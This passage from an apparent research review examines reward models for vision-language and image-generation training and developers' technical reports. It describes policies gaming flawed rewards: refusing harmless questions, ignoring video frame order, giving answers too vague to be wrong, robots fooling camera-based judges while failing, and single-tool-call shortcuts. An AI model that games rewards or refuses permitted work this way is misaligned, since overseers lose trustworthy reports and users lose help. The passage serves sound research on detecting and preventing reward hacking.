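Chung, Joshi and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning mainly improves perception, which seems to contradict the finding that GRPO left perception errors almost unchanged. Earlier training may explain the difference. The large perceptual gains appeared in models that had already had strong fine-tuning on text reasoning, while models that went straight to reinforcement learning on images, as in the PEARL experiment, improved only modestly. The two teams also measured perception differently, one with separate questions about the diagram and the other by errors in written solutions.

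Integration errors are a particular problem for PEARL's checklist because a policy can make them and still answer every question on it correctly. The policy then earns the full perception reward, and only the wrong final answer reveals the error. Penalising that answer again lowers the probability of every token in the solution.

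## Reward hacking experiments: what policies do to a reward that sees poorly

A rising reward doesn't show whether a policy has improved or is exploiting a flaw in the reward. Researchers need a second measure that isn't used in training, such as a stronger judge, a simulator or human ratings. They can then optimise a policy hard against a weak visual reward and use the second measure to check whether its outputs get worse.

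### Rewards that favour refusing

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters on questions about images. The models should answer the harmless questions and refuse the risky ones. They fine-tuned each model on example responses, then trained it with GRPO on 649 questions, 36% of them risky.

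The simplest reward checks only whether the response contains a stock refusal phrase. On a risky question, a refusal earns +3 and anything else −3. On a harmless question, a refusal earns −1.5 and anything else +1.5. Refusing therefore has the higher expected reward when the chance that a question is risky is above one third. A policy that couldn't tell risky questions from harmless ones would earn slightly more by refusing everything than by answering everything. On a harmless question, a false answer earns as much as a true one.

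An answer-aware reward adds points when a response uses words from a reference written by another model. An evidence-aware reward also compares the response with a list of things visible in the image.

The referee, Qwen3-VL-235B, received the image, the question, its risk label and the reference response. It labelled a response as hacking if, for example, it refused needlessly or ignored the question. The reward hacking rate is the share of responses with this label:

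| Model size | Outcome only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware, by keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Adding questions of uncertain risk raised the 2B model's rate under the outcome-only reward to 48.1%. On those questions, this reward gave 2.0 for refusing and 0.5 for answering, which further increased the incentive to refuse.

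Some of these failures may have existed before reinforcement learning. To separate them, Yao and colleagues calculated a newly rewarded failure rate, which is the hacking rate among responses that earn more reward than the model's earlier response to the same question. Suppose 40 of 100 responses show hacking, and 50 earn more reward than before, including 25 that show hacking. The ordinary hacking rate is 40%, but the newly rewarded failure rate is 50%, so hacking is more common among the responses that gained reward. The newly rewarded failure rate exceeded the ordinary hacking rate for the 2B and 32B models under both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward.

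Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new failures. The measure alone doesn't establish this, because it doesn't account for whether the earlier response was also a failure. Their direct comparison of responses from before and after reinforcement learning is stronger evidence. The referee scored both sets out of 10, and under the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the 32B model's responses scored lower afterward. The average drop was 0.64 points. Since only 18.3% of the responses counted as hacking, many of the others must have worsened in milder ways.

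With the answer-aware reward, the average score rose at every model size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points, although 26.4% of the 32B model's responses still got worse. Part of this improvement may come from the test's design, because the reward gives credit for words from the reference response and the referee uses the same reference when grading.

The referee is also a vision-language model from the same family as the policies, so it may misread an image in the same way they do. This matters less for needless refusals, which are easy to recognise from the text. That is a reason not to read the results as mainly about vision. The same scores would push a text-only model towards refusing, and Yao and colleagues didn't run a text-only version.

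### Checking visual evidence by keyword

The evidence-aware reward depends more directly on images. Before training, a model listed the visible objects, people and actions in each image, about 19 entries on average. The reward increases when a response mentions listed items and decreases when it uses content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference response.

Such a list has the same gaps as the object labels that CHAIR uses. A response earns the same evidence bonus whether it says a chair is on the table or under it, and it loses reward for correctly mentioning an object missing from the list.

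This check raised the hacking rate by 2.2 to 3.4 points compared with the answer-aware reward. With only 320 test questions, a 2.2-point rise is about seven responses and could be chance at any one size. Chance is a less likely explanation because the rate rose at all four sizes.

For questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a judge that labelled each response as grounded in the image, partly grounded or not grounded. On these questions, the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They argue that adding visual evidence to a reward helps only if the check is reliable. That is plausible, but the task changed along with the check. The policy was also trained and evaluated with the same judge, Qwen3-VL-235B.

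A reward for format alone did worse on charts. It rose 4.7-fold during training while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold, and the referee's scores fell.

### Extreme and ordinary rewards

In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave +5 for one exact refusal sentence, +1 for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else. Long responses lost further points. The reward didn't depend on the image or the question, so a policy that refuses everything is optimizing the reward as specified. No developer would use such a reward, and the resulting hacking rates don't predict what happens with a plausible one.

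The test is more useful for comparing algorithms. GRPO's hacking rate was 48% to 53%, depending on model size. RLOO, which also compares responses within a group but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, reached 67% to 68%. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% with the 2B model to 45.5% with the 8B model. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. But GRPO was the slowest to gain reward in the 2B runs, so it may have had less time to find the refusal sentence.

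The outcome-only reward is more realistic, since matching refusal phrases is a simple check, though the researchers deliberately made it favour refusals. An ordinary reward can also do damage. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on geometry questions with a reward for correct answers and correct format. After 400 steps, its benchmark accuracy had risen from 17.5% to 43.6% in one run and 45.3% in another. On a separate test, which required the model to correctly read a named point's coordinates from both versions of a plot, its accuracy fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%.

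The policy could improve without getting better at reading diagrams, even though the reward did not score wrong answers as right. When trained with a plain grey image in place of every real one, the 3B model still made 52% of the usual gain on benchmarks with real images, and a 7B model made 78%.

Training with this reward can also improve reading. In the 7B model's ordinary run, accuracy on the coordinate test rose by 3.5 points. Training with the same kind of reward on questions that required finding a point in the image, such as the lowest one, helped far more, raising accuracy on new and more crowded plots from 42.5% to 87.5%.

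### When a video model ignores the order of events

A developer can also penalise answers that don't depend on the visual input. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, did this with Qwen3-VL-8B and questions about videos. During training, the model answered each question twice, once with the video intact and once with its frames in random order. The reward was

0.9 × correct + 0.1 × well formatted − λ × (correct and unchanged by shuffling)

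where each term is 1 or 0 and λ sets the size of the penalty. Xu tested the model on 640 other questions about the order of actions and events, each with five options. The share of answers that stay the same after shuffling measures how far the model ignores that order.

Without a penalty, this share stayed between 75% and 78% for about 16 steps, then rose to about 91% by step 24. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve. With λ at 1, the share rose to 89% and then fell to 67%, so the policy learned the shortcut and then partly unlearned it. With λ at 2, the share settled at 48%.

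| Penalty λ | Unchanged by shuffling | Correct | Correct and unchanged | Correct but changed by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% | 4% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% | 14% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% | 17% |

The last column, the difference between the previous two, gives some support to Xu's claim that the penalty made the model use the video more. Correct answers that depended on frame order rose from 4% to 17%, but overall accuracy fell by 27 points. Xu attributes most of that drop to losing the accuracy the model had gained from the shortcut.

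The formula suggests another explanation. With λ at 1, a correct, well-formatted answer that stays the same when the frames are shuffled earns 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. With λ at 2, the correct answer earns −1. The policy can therefore gain reward by getting such questions wrong, or by recognising shuffled frames and changing its answer. Either trick would look like progress on the test, which uses the same shuffling as the penalty. "Stop watching" also overstates what the test measures, because a model can use the content of every frame and still ignore their order.

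Xu also applied the penalty for 50 steps at different points in the unpenalised run. Starting before the jump reduced the share of unchanged answers to 60%, while starting after it left the share between 78% and 88%. Applying the penalty early looks better, but the run with λ at 1 from the beginning also formed the shortcut and then reversed it, over 150 steps, so a late penalty may just need longer to work. All the penalised runs used one model and one seed.

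### Image generators and the look of a high reward

When a policy generates images, the reward model has to score the image itself instead of text about an image. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro against several such rewards. Training against HPS, a model of human preferences, led to oversaturated colours and unrealistic scenes. Training against an object detector led to simpler pictures centred on the requested objects, which were often duplicated or misshapen. Combining the two rewards only partly reduced these problems.

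The researchers then gave existing reward models 202 pairs of images in which only one image had a visible defect, such as a distorted object. HPS scored the image without the defect higher in 108 pairs, little better than guessing. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, because it looks for the objects in the prompt and can find a tennis racket even if the frame is bent. A tie neither rewards nor penalizes the defect, so it doesn't train the generator to avoid it.

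Hong and colleagues built another reward by using about 200 example images to refine the instructions to Qwen2.5-VL-7B until it recognised defects. This reward scored the defect-free image higher in 80% of the pairs. Adding it to HPS during training raised GPT-4o's realism rating for the smaller generator from 0.45 to 0.58, while its aesthetics rating fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

The overall effect of HPS depended on the generator. Training the 1-billion-parameter version against HPS alone raised GPT-4o's ratings for realism, aesthetics and fit with the prompt, despite the visible defects. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the realism rating fell from 0.55 to 0.47 and the rating for fit with the prompt fell slightly.

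Other reward models have produced their own recognisable look. In *DiT-Reward* (2026), training against either of two reward models eventually led to images that had rigid, front-facing faces and objects, contained invented details and followed the prompt less closely. As with the long answers in LLaVA-RLHF, the policy exaggerated a feature that often goes with quality.

Training against a learned reward can still bring real improvement. In blind comparisons in *Z-Reward* (2026), the share of people who preferred the trained generator's images exceeded the share who preferred the original's by 41.3 percentage points.

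In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) survey remedies for reward hacking, including keeping the generator close to real images and penalising images on which the reward model is uncertain. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines a preference model, trained on about 5 million votes, with a separate penalty for kinds of hacking that the developers have already observed, so new kinds can go unpenalised.

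### Wrong images that a model has picked

Picking the best of a few images is much milder optimisation than reinforcement learning, but it can still mislead a judge. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) had InternVL3.5-8B pick one of 16 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for each of 398 prompts, then compared the picks with single images from a version of the generator trained against an object detector. The table gives the share of images that each judge accepted as matching the prompt.

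| Judge | Picked from 16 | One image after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.1% | 76.6% |
| Object detector | 59.5% | 70.4% |

People rated the trained generator's images 5.5 points better than the picks. Qwen3-VL-8B rated the two about equal because it accepted 34.7% of the picks that people called wrong (about 41 of 118), but only 18.8% of the trained generator's wrong images (about 18 of 96). In one wrong pick that it accepted, a mouse lay inside a bowl instead of in the position the prompt asked for.

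Bhatnagar's explanation is that a vision-language model had preferred each pick to 15 other images, so the wrong picks tend to have errors that such models overlook. Two other vision-language judges made the same kind of mistake. But the two sets of images come from different generators, so selection may not account for the whole gap.

The detector erred in the other direction. It accepted 89.7% of the trained generator's correct images but only 78.9% of the picker's correct images, which doubled the gap that people saw. The detector works much like the reward the generator had trained on. An evaluator that resembles either the reward or the picker can therefore distort the comparison. This is another reason to be cautious about the chart result from Yao and colleagues.

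### Robots that earn reward for failing

Reward hacking is easier to verify in simulated robot experiments, because the simulator records where every object is. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used Qwen3-VL-8B to judge from video whether a simulated robot had completed its task. In a nut-assembly task, the reward rose during training, but the robot never succeeded. The model often labeled the task complete too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut.

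False positives are very harmful when successes are rare. In a can-moving task, the judge wrongly reported success in 26.1% of the unfinished clips. If a robot succeeded in one of 100 attempts and the same error rate applied to its failures, about 26 of the 27 rewards would go to failures.

The remedy was to rewrite the judge's instructions using a few demonstrations, giving far more weight to avoiding false positives than to recognising every success. For the can task, false positives fell to zero, while the share of real successes the judge recognised fell from 100% to 68.8%. These figures may be optimistic because they come from the same three demonstrations that guided the rewriting. But robots also learned better with the new instructions. On a physical robot that had to put a lid on a pot, they gave a 20% higher success rate after about 100 attempts and roughly matched a hand-written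 reward.

A visual reward can also confuse two objects. *CriticHack* (2026) measures this in simulation, such as when a robot should open the middle drawer but pulls the upper one further out. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* that wrong-object failures in this simulation rose along with successes.

Guan and colleagues' own experiment shows that a judge can miss a larger share of failures even when the policy hasn't exploited it. A simulated arm had to place a cube in a tray and let go. The policy learned only from attempts that the simulator confirmed as successful, while a vision-language model judged the results without affecting the training. Training raised the success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. When the arm failed by still holding the cube above the tray floor, the judge accepted 31.1% of those attempts before training and 50.0%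 after. But these failures became much rarer, so the ones the judge accepted fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts.

In more of the remaining failures, the cube was below the tray's rim, which hid the gap underneath from the low camera. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 of these failures and none of 160 with the cube above the rim. Refitting the policy to all its attempts, good and bad, produced about half of the increase in the share of failures that the judge missed, so learning from successes was only part of the cause.

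Needless refusals and a fixed style can arise with any flawed reward, including one for text. The hidden gap is specific to images, because the camera doesn't record the fact that decides the label. A better language model or a longer critique wouldn't recover that fact, though another camera angle might. If a policy were trained on this judge's verdicts, it could earn reward by lowering the cube behind the rim without ever letting go.

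## What developers report about reward models in released systems

In most of the experiments above, researchers trained models to test one idea at a time. Companies that release vision-language models describe in technical reports how they reward answers about images in much larger training runs. They seldom publish a controlled comparison for each choice and can leave out failures, so the reports are better evidence of what developers do than of why it works.

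Since 2025, these developers have mostly used automatic checks for tasks with a known answer and a learned reward model or judge for the rest. *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same trend towards combining several sources of reward.

### Llama 3: adding vision to a text reward model

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an early account of how Meta built a reward model for its vision-language models. These models had an image encoder and extra cross-attention layers, which let the language model use the encoder's output as it processed each word. For the reward model, Meta combined the encoder and cross-attention layers from the model trained to chat about images with the language layers from the text reward model. It then trained the encoder and cross-attention layers on image preferences and kept the language layers frozen.

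Meta found that freezing the language layers generally made the reward model more accurate, especially when it judged from its own knowledge or assessed writing quality. Meta gives no figures for this, but it is consistent with the later finding in *BaseReward* and *MSRL* that reward models can learn much of what makes an answer good in general from text preferences. Meta's design also lets preference training improve the image encoder, unlike IXC-2.5-Reward, which froze the visual parts.

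Meta also added a penalty on the squared scores to keep the scores from drifting, which the Bradley-Terry loss alone doesn't prevent. The penalty may reduce accuracy, as a similar one did in *BaseReward*.

Meta collected preferences by having annotators compare answers from two models on a seven-level scale. The models came from a pool of its best recent models, which it updated every week. Annotators could also edit the chosen answer to remove mistakes, because vision tasks "have a low tolerance for inaccuracies". The edited answer ranked above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one. This combines ranking with the kind of correction used in RLHF-V. Meta made editing optional because requiring it would have produced fewer labels.

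Meta also used a language model to add errors to good answers by changing objects, attributes or calculations. For the reward model, it changed words tied to the image, such as numbers or visible text, to encourage judgements based on what the image shows. Changing only a number should leave fewer traces in the wording than POVID's longer rewrites did.

The reward model had a fairly modest role in Meta's vision training. It selected the best-written solutions from those that had already reached the right answer. The policy learned directly from preference pairs through DPO, so it was never trained against the reward model by reinforcement learning.

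Some of those solutions had wrong explanations, and Meta saw this more often on questions that the model rarely got right, because a correct answer to a hard question is more likely to be a guess. Suppose a question has four options and the model guesses whenever it can't solve it. If it can solve the question in 80% of attempts, about 6% of its correct answers are guesses. If it can solve it in only 10% of attempts, about 69% are guesses. Meta dropped solutions to questions with a low success rate, which removes many lucky guesses but also the hardest questions.

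### Tasks with a checkable answer

Later developers rely much more on reinforcement learning with verifiers. Examples are ByteDance (*Seed1.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025), Alibaba (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), Z.ai and Tsinghua University (*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking*, 2025), and Moonshot AI (*Kimi K2.5*, 2026).

| Model | Rewarded for matching a known answer or rule | Scored by a learned reward model or judge |
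|---|---|---|
| Seed1.5-VL | Science and mathematics, object location, puzzles, some visual instructions | General questions about images |
| GLM-4.5V | Mathematics, charts, text reading, object location, actions on a screen | Long documents, answers without an exact match, fluency |
| Qwen3-VL | Mathematics, code, logic, object location, puzzles, format | Open-ended answers, compared with a reference |
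| Kimi K2.5 | Object location, counting, charts, documents, science and mathematics | One generative reward model for text and images |

The right check depends on the task. Z.ai points out that "43" and "43.0" are the same answer to a mathematics problem but different transcriptions of a sign. Its reward for reading text is

reward = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer text

where the edit distance is the number of characters that have to change. Transcribing "43" as "43.0" adds two characters to make four, so the reward is 0.5. When the model has to locate objects, the reward is the share of its boxes that overlap the correct ones by enough. Unlike a reward for the final answer to a geometry problem, these rewards directly measure part of what the model has read from the image.

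Several developers also remove questions that a model can answer without seeing the image. ByteDance dropped science and mathematics problems that were solvable from the text alone, or from the text and a caption. Moonshot filtered its problems in a similar way. Alibaba discarded mathematics problems that a text-only Qwen3 model could solve, but it did so for the worked examples it used before reinforcement learning. This filtering makes sense because the policies in *Same Reward, Different Skills* improved so much when trained on blank images. However, a stronger policy may still be able to guess the answer to a problem that one text model fails to solve.

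ByteDance and Z.ai also turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. Without options, the policy that misread the triangle's 5 as a 6 would probably answer 13.4 and receive no reward.

ByteDance deliberately has its reward model score only the final solution, not the reasoning. This gives the policy more freedom to find useful ways of reasoning. The academic perception rewards instead check what the policy extracts from the image during its reasoning. ByteDance's approach avoids errors from such checks, but it gives no direct signal when a misreading of the image happens to lead to the right answer.

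### Rewards for open-ended answers

For general questions, ByteDance had annotators rate several answers on a five-point scale, mark problems such as hallucinations and explain them. Annotators also picked the answer that needed the least editing and corrected it. The latest reward model ranked the answers beforehand as a guide, which ByteDance says made the labels more consistent and objective. The ranking may also make annotators more likely to accept the reward model's mistakes. If the model misses a false detail and ranks that answer first, a hurried annotator may leave it in first place, and the next reward model trains on the same mistake.

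ByteDance avoids planting errors in answers because reward models learn the patterns that distinguish edited answers from originals. This agrees with Li, Wen and colleagues and departs from Meta's practice a year earlier. ByteDance instead samples several answers to questions with known solutions and ranks correct answers first, incorrect answers in the requested format second, and incorrect answers in the wrong format third.

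ByteDance's reward model reads two answers and predicts which is better, once in each order to reduce position bias. The company found this design more robust than a Bradley-Terry scorer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues copied the design for *BaseReward* and found a well-tuned scorer slightly more accurate. The two teams used different data, so both results may hold in their own settings.

During reinforcement learning, ByteDance also gives the reward model a reference answer, either the known solution or the best of several answers from an earlier version of the policy. Unlike a known solution, an answer from the earlier policy may contain the same misreading as the answer being scored.

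To choose the prompts for this stage, ByteDance has its strongest internal models write several answers to each one. It then drops any prompt for which the reward model's highest score is close to its average score. Some of the dropped prompts may involve small print or distant objects that the reward model can't make out, and losing them would leave the policy with less practice on difficult images.

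Alibaba uses two judges for open-ended tasks, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B and the language model Qwen3. Both compare the policy's answer with a reference, which lets Qwen3 grade answers about images even though it takes only text. Alibaba says this approach avoids penalising correct answers for unusual wording. The reference doesn't help either judge check details that it leaves out.

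Z.ai adds a text-based reward model that scores fluency and how well an answer follows instructions. With this model alone, a well-written hallucination would score higher than an awkward but accurate sentence, so the other rewards have to measure accuracy.

Moonshot trains one generative reward model on both text and image tasks, grouping them by ability instead of by type of input. *BaseReward* recommends keeping a separate reward model for text, but Moonshot started from a much larger model trained on text and images together, so sharing a reward model may hurt its performance less. Moonshot also reports that reinforcement learning on visual tasks raised scores on text benchmarks, for example from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. That training used rewards for correct outcomes, so the gains aren't evidence about the shared reward model.

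### How one weak verifier spoiled a training run

Z.ai gives the most detailed account of a failure. In one training run, the verifier for science and mathematics was well tuned, but the verifiers for miscellaneous single-image and multi-image questions were not. On single-image questions, the policy adjusted its outputs to gain reward without becoming more accurate. On multi-image questions, it found shortcuts that repeatedly fooled the verifier.

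After about 150 steps, the damage spread to science and mathematics. The reward there stopped rising, even though the verifier was sound, and scores on MMMU, MathVista and a test of scientific diagrams fell sharply. Z.ai concludes that a weak verifier in any area can make the whole training run collapse.

This is plausible because all the tasks train the same weights, so a habit that earns reward on one can carry over to the others. Z.ai mainly blames the multi-image verifier, but two verifiers were weak at once, and the curves don't show how much each contributed. The conclusion is also stronger than one failed run can support. As Z.ai notes, other researchers have found that imperfect or even random rewards can sometimes help.

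In pilot runs, the policy also learned to give answers that were too vague to be wrong. After more than 500 iterations, it answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and some language-model judges gave this answer a high reward. A judge with better vision wouldn't necessarily have helped, since a text-only policy could learn to give the same kind of answer. Z.ai now requires the policy to mark its final answer so that a program can compare it with the reference, and recommends testing each verifier on typical outputs before training.

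Models that Alibaba trained to examine images with tools learned a different shortcut, which was to make a single tool call whatever the task required. One reward checked the final answer, and another checked whether the model interpreted the tools' output sensibly. Alibaba then added a reward for making about as many calls as Qwen2.5-VL-72B estimated the task needed. This discourages the single-call shortcut, but a model could still earn the reward with calls that reveal nothing useful.

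A model can also retain faulty generalizations from earlier training. Alibaba uses difficult clock faces and counting tasks with surprising answers to correct them. A model that always answers that a dog has four legs would lose reward on a picture of a dog with three. Such pictures are cases where the generalization fails, like the pairs Li, Wen and colleagues weighted more heavily because the wording cue failed.

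Moonshot reports that *Kimi K2.5* sometimes ignored images after learning to follow instructions and use tools from text examples alone. Moonshot then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on tasks that required the image, and performance on visual benchmarks rose steadily. This shows that rewarding the final answer can teach a model to use images, provided that the questions can't be answered without them.

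Developers don't seem to rely on the drift penalty to prevent reward hacking. Z.ai removed it because it held back the model's abilities. ByteDance uses no penalty on tasks with a verifier. On general prompts, it uses a coefficient of 0.00001 to limit reward hacking. Rewards on those prompts range from 0 to 1, so a divergence of 1,000 would lower the reward by only 0.01. Most of the protection probably has to come from the rewards and the choice of prompts.

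### Gains across tasks

Z.ai also ran one of the few controlled comparisons in these reports. It trained GLM-4.1V-Thinking separately on science and mathematics, on reading charts and text, on locating objects and on operating a screen, and in another run on all four together. Training on one kind of task often improved others. The mixed run did best in three of the five areas tested, but not on locating objects or operating a screen. It had more training data than any of the separate runs, which may explain part of its advantage.

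The developers observed at the time that skills left out of reinforcement learning held up well. But in *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), which describes a later model trained on more than 30 kinds of task, they report that unrewarded skills sometimes declined, particularly those unlike anything in the training mix. This is a reason to reward many visual skills, even though each additional verifier is another possible weak point. The newer system records rewards separately for each source of data, which should make a faulty verifier easier to find.

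Reinforcement learning improved GLM-5V-Turbo's perception more than its reasoning. Scores rose by 7.7 points on charts and 4.2 on text reading, but only 1.8 on science and mathematics. This fits the finding of Chung, Joshi and colleagues that reinforcement learning mainly improves perception, though such gains are hard to compare across benchmarks of different difficulty. The developers say that even the strongest models of early 2026 still commonly make errors in fine detail and spatial understanding. They also trained the model to criticise its own misreadings of screens, and say this reduced several recurring errors.

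For closed models, Alibaba provides a comparison on HallusionBench, which tests whether a model reasons correctly about what an image shows.

| Model | With reasoning | With little or no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.7 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | 65.7 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.7 | 60.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 60.4 | 55.1 |

Alibaba's own model scored highest, but only one point above GPT-5 with reasoning. Every model scored higher with reasoning, GPT-5 by 12 points, which is far more than the gap between the top two developers. All four models are from 2025, and their scores depend on all of their training, so they don't measure whose rewards for visual accuracy work best.
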